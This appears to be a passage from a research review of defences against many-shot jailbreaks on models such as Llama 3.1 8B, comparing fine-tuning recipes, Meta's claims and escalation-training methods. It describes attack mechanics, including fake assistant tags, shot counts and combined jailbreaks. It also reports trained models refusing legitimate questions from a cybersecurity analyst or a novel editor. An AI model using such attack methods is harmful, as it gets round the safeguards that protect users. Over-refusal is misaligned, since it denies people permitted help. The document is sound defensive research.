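Ackerman and Panickssery project that the NLL per token falls to 1.0 on the first set of harmful questions at about 256 shots. The logarithm of 1.0 is zero, so the projection can be checked by finding where their fitted lines reach zero. With imitation tags, the line starts at 0.10 and falls by 0.013 with each doubling of the number of shots, so it reaches zero after 7.7 doublings, or about 210 shots. With real tags, it takes 9.1 doublings, or about 550 shots. Starting from the values measured at 48 shots instead gives about 240 shots with imitation tags and 320 with real tags.

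The estimate is therefore reasonable for imitation tags and a little low for real ones. Their figures imply 125 tokens per shot, so 210 to 550 shots would take about 26,000 to 69,000 tokens. Many current models accept prompts of this length.

But they expected harmful answers only to begin at an NLL of 1.0. The original model's NLL was already below 1.0 at 48 shots with imitation tags, and the judges still rated 99% of its answers appropriate. With real tags, almost half of its answers were harmful when the logarithm of the NLL reached −0.11. For the trained model to get that low with imitation tags, the number of shots would have to double nearly 11 times from 48, to about 84,000 examples, or more than 10 million tokens.

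On this reading, the defence is much stronger against the plain attack than its inventors claimed. However, by the same calculation, if the logarithms are natural, a second jailbreak that lowered the NLL by 13% at 48 shots could help the attacker as much as all those extra examples. Ackerman and Panickssery tested no combined attacks and no attacks tailored to the trained model.

Ackerman and Panickssery could also have tested longer attacks instead of relying on a projection. They describe Llama 3.1 8B as having an 8,192-token window, but the model accepts much longer inputs. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LongSafety*, ran it with limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, and Chen and colleagues attacked it with up to 256 shots. A 128,000-token prompt could hold about 1,000 of Ackerman and Panickssery's examples, so anyone who repeats their training could test attacks 20 times as long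 as those in the original study.

### What the training cost

The model did not do significantly worse on OR-Bench, the parity task or MT-Bench after training. The parity result is weaker evidence, though, because the training included number puzzles with a similar format. The model may have kept its ability to learn from examples only on the kind of task it practised.

The clearest drawback was the change in style, which made the judges like the trained model's replies less in long, harmless conversations. For example, when a user asked how to reduce the risk of diabetes, the original model gave a numbered list with explanations, while the trained model gave a short paragraph.

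The results were more reassuring when the judges rated the replies one at a time. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, they rated 88% and 69% of the trained model's replies appropriate, compared with 93% and 78% for the original. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the confidence intervals included drops of up to 13 and 21 percentage points, so the test could have missed a real problem.

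Ackerman and Panickssery think a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would fix the change in style. This is plausible because the training conversations came from only two collections. A company could add the attacks to the much larger mix it already uses for safety training, then repeat the comparison on long chats.

The training improved the model's refusals. After a long history of harmful requests and refusals, the judges preferred the trained model's next refusal 67% to 70% of the time on the second set of questions, and the original model's 11% to 15% of the time. The original model usually said that it couldn't help, while the trained model explained what was wrong with the request and sometimes offered an alternative.

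### Two approaches they abandoned

The researchers also tried activation steering but abandoned it. They used patterns meant to make the model treat the invented replies as someone else's words. One pattern came from their earlier research on how Llama recognises its own writing. They calculated a second by comparing the model's internal state on user tags and assistant tags, and a third by comparing its state on the text inside those tags.

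The researchers tried adding the patterns at many layers of the model and at many strengths, without success. They then added the patterns during fine-tuning, and also tried random patterns and patterns that training adjusted, but none reliably beat fine-tuning alone.

These failed attempts at steering all used patterns about who wrote the text. Steering with a pattern that made the model more inclined to refuse might work better, although the results in *Belief Dynamics* suggest that it might only delay the attack.

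In the other abandoned approach, the researchers also calculated the loss on the invented assistant's harmful answers in some of the attacks, after a certain number of shots. They wanted to sharpen the model's distinction between real and fake assistants by training it to predict what each would write. This flattened the slopes, and the model's answers looked good on the other tests.

Ackerman and Panickssery nevertheless judged the method too dangerous to pursue, because the model might have been learning the harmful behaviour. Lowering the loss on a harmful answer makes the model better at writing it, and the model has only the tags to distinguish when it should refuse instead. An attacker who got the model to continue the fake assistant's part might then receive better harmful answers than before the training. With an open model, the attacker could do this simply by ending the prompt with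 a fake assistant tag. Tests of the real assistant's replies would not reveal the problem.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why only one of them flattened the slope.

| | Anil and colleagues | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 2.0 family | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Shots in training | 1 to 10 | 8 to 65 |
| Longest attack tested after training | 30 shots | 48 shots |
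| Amount of fine-tuning text | About a billion tokens | At most 33 million tokens |
| Effect on slope | Little or none | Much flatter |

The length of the attacks may partly explain the disagreement. Claude 2.0 gave no harmful answers to requests about regulated goods at 8 shots, so training on up to 10 shots may have included few attacks that would have worked. Training on up to 65 shots includes many prompts where the model would otherwise have complied. But length can't be the whole explanation, since the slope in the earlier study seems to have stayed the same even at the lengths used in training. The amount of training can't explain the disagreement, because Anil and colleagues used at least 30 times as much text.

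Ackerman and Panickssery credit the imitation tags, reporting that the model trained without them did not generalise beyond its training set. A model that always sees the same tags could learn a rule that applies only to that format, and varying the tags forces it to respond to the content of the examples. However, the paper gives no figures for training without imitation tags, and it is unclear why familiar tags would have stopped the earlier training from working on familiar attacks.

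Model size may also matter. Larger models tend to learn faster from examples. In experiments by Arora and colleagues, they also needed more fine-tuning to suppress a behaviour, although the largest model tested had only 114 million parameters. The recipe could therefore work on an 8-billion-parameter model and fail on one many times larger.

To settle this, a developer could train both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 in four ways, with short or long attacks and with or without imitation tags, using the same amount of text in each run. They would then measure the slope at the trained lengths and at up to about 1,000 shots. If the slope flattened only with imitation tags, Ackerman and Panickssery's explanation would be right. If it flattened in the small model but not in the large one, the method would be much less useful to companies that serve large models.

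Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, or the slope of any large model trained on many-shot attacks in this way. The best evidence that similar training works on a large model is a claim by Meta.

### Meta's claim about Llama 3

In 2024, Meta reported that it fine-tuned its Llama 3 models on examples in which safe behaviour follows demonstrations of unsafe behaviour. It said this effectively neutralised attacks with as many as 256 shots, with little or no effect on false refusals and most measures of helpfulness. Its published safety results focus on the largest model, with 405 billion parameters.

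Meta tested this Llama model on invented chat histories full of unsafe exchanges, each followed by an unrelated request, and reported that it was safer than two unnamed competitors. But Meta had no harmless version of the many-shot test, so it did not measure false refusals on such prompts. Its reassurance about refusals therefore doesn't apply to harmless many-shot prompts, such as a moderator's prompt with 300 labelled hateful comments.

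Meta also left out most of what another developer would need to copy or check the method. It did not publish the number, lengths or role tags of the attacks in the training data, or the success rate at each number of shots before and after training. Without those success rates, outsiders can't tell whether the training flattened the slope or only raised the intercept. The tests are internal, and Meta acknowledges that nobody else can reproduce the figures.

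Independent results for the smallest model in the family are much worse than Meta's claim suggests. Llama 3.1 8B gave inappropriate answers to about 45% of the 48-shot attacks using Ackerman and Panickssery's first set of questions, and Chen and colleagues measured a peak attack success rate of 63.5%, at 64 shots. The training may have worked less well on the small model, or Meta's test may have been easier. Meta did find that smaller models needed a larger share of safety data and had more trouble balancing safety against false refusals.

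Meta's earlier training of Llama 3.1 8B might also help explain why Ackerman and Panickssery succeeded. If that training included similar attacks, their 4,000 examples may have strengthened a behaviour the model already partly had. Repeating their method on a model not trained on such attacks would test this.

### Training on longer and more varied material

Huang and colleagues built a public dataset for long-context safety, with 17,000 samples that average 40,900 tokens. In one of its eight tasks, 10 to 200 dialogues with harmful replies come before a final dialogue with a safe reply. Other tasks hide a harmful statement in a long document, or place a safety-related conversation after 10 to 30 harmless ones. The team fine-tuned six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using inputs of up to 32,000 tokens.

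Safety scores for the two tracked models stopped improving much after about 400 training steps, or 3,200 samples. This is close to the 4,000 examples in Ackerman and Panickssery's recipe, so a few thousand samples may be enough for a small model.

The next table gives scores for two of the six models. Fully harmful contexts include many-shot attacks and questions about crime novels. In the last row, the input limit is 128,000 tokens instead of 32,000.

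| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, before and after | Qwen2.5-7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 43.2 → 50.6 | 51.4 → 66.5 |
| Fully harmful contexts | 29.9 → 41.9 | 54.1 → 71.2 |
| All tasks, higher limit | 49.3 → 50.7 | 49.6 → 64.6 |

Qwen kept its improvement at the higher limit, while Llama lost most of its own. Average scores on both short and long general-ability tasks rose slightly for all six models.

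The benchmark is multiple choice, so it is hard to tell how much the training would help against a real attack. After the harmful dialogues, the model gives the letter of one of four prepared answers. This interrupts the pattern that a many-shot attack relies on, because the model no longer has to write the next reply in the series. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that results on multiple-choice questions are weak evidence of how a model would answer freely.

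The benchmark also counts some unhelpful answers as safe. In one task, the model reads a crime novel and has to say what crime a character committed, how they did it and how they could escape the law. The "safe" choice is to reject the question as harmful. An editor checking a plot would want an answer, so a higher score on this task partly measures over-refusal. In another example, someone who says they are a cybersecurity analyst asks about common hacking techniques and tools. The original models name some well-known ones, while the trained models refuse.

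To test whether the training samples had to be long, the researchers removed the long contexts but kept the same questions and safe answers, then mixed these short samples with ordinary long documents and instructions. Llama scored 50.4 with the short samples and 54.5 with the long ones, up from 43.2 before training. Qwen scored 59.1 and 63.7, up from 51.4. The researchers fairly conclude that short safety data can't replace long safety data, but on both models the short samples still gave more than 60% of the improvement that the long ones did, and they take much less compute to train on.

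### Training on gradual escalation

Other developers have trained models on conversations that escalate step by step. *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains two models against each other. An attacking model exchanges messages with the target for up to five rounds to draw out a harmful answer. When the target gives one, the researchers produce a safer version, continue the conversation from both replies and score how each continuation ends.

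The target then learns to prefer replies that lead to safer and more helpful endings. This can correct an early reply that looks harmless but makes a later one dangerous, which training only on the last reply would miss. Over three rounds of training, the attacker's average success rate against six models rose from 58% to 64%, so the target faced increasingly difficult attacks.

*MUSE* (2025) describes a similar defence that finds attacks with a tree search, which explores different ways a conversation could continue. After training, the study's own attack still succeeded 1.5% to 47.5% of the time, depending on the model.

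Both methods mainly target gradual escalation, but Chen and colleagues also tested them on many-shot attacks. The table shows the percentage of HarmBench attacks that succeeded and scores on the GSM8K mathematics test.

| Model and training | Many-shot | Crescendo | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no added training | 63.5 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MTSA | 28.0 | 34.5 | 74.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MUSE | 25.0 | 31.0 | 75.8 |
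| Qwen2.5-7B, no added training | 39.5 | 48.8 | 89.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MTSA | 16.5 | 20.0 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MUSE | 14.5 | 18.5 | 87.0 |

One study reports that training on short, escalating conversations more than halves the success of many-shot attacks, but its figures are suspiciously regular. On Llama, MTSA reduced successful attacks by 55% to 58% in all eight combinations of attack and test set, and MUSE reduced them by 59% to 61%. Training on escalation should help more against Crescendo than against invented exchanges, but the reductions were almost the same for both. The study's figures for refusal examples were similarly regular, so an independent team should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on it.

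MUSE increased over-refusal on Qwen as well as Llama. Qwen's rate rose from 19.3% to 25.6% on XSTest and from 1.6% to 11.6% on OKTest. Chen and colleagues didn't report this measure for MTSA, but Guo and colleagues say their training didn't cause over-refusal.

SafeEnd, with its single refusal example, beat both MTSA and MUSE on safety and usefulness in this comparison. It needed no training, while MTSA took 5.5 hours to train and MUSE took 4.2. However, the comparison did not include training on many-shot attacks themselves. Ackerman and Panickssery's recipe would be a stronger competitor, since it nearly eliminated inappropriate answers in their own tests without increasing over-refusal.

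### Could the training block legitimate examples?

This kind of training teaches a model to keep its usual behaviour when the examples in its prompt show different behaviour. This is right when the prompt contains 200 dangerous answers, but users often supply examples to change how the model behaves.

Tone is the most obvious thing this training could distort. Ackerman and Panickssery trained Llama to reply politely after as many as 65 rude answers. If a novelist showed the trained model 20 insults from a bad-tempered character and asked for the next line of dialogue, it could make the character too polite. A test that counts refusals wouldn't detect this. A clear instruction to write in the character's voice might solve the problem, but the published tests don't include requests like this.

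A moderator's examples contain hateful comments, but unlike in an attack, the answers are harmless labels, and the model could learn to recognise this difference. A model that has learned not to copy harmful answers should still follow these examples, but one that has learned to refuse whenever it sees a lot of harmful text would not. Ackerman and Panickssery's flat slopes are compatible with either rule, and their harmless puzzles can't be used to tell which one the model learned because the puzzles contain no harmful text.

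Harmless examples stopped helping after Anil and colleagues' supervised training, so it is worth testing whether training weakens a model's ability to learn from examples. A developer could give the original and trained models the same hateful comments with three kinds of label: ordinary ones, a company's private category names, and ordinary labels with their meanings swapped. The swapped labels test whether examples can still override the labels' usual meanings, without asking the model to write anything harmful. Comparing the two models' accuracy at 10, 50 and 300 examples would show whether the trained model learns more slowly. If it does, the developer could add similar tasks to the training mix alongside the number puzzles, and reserve some types of task for testing.
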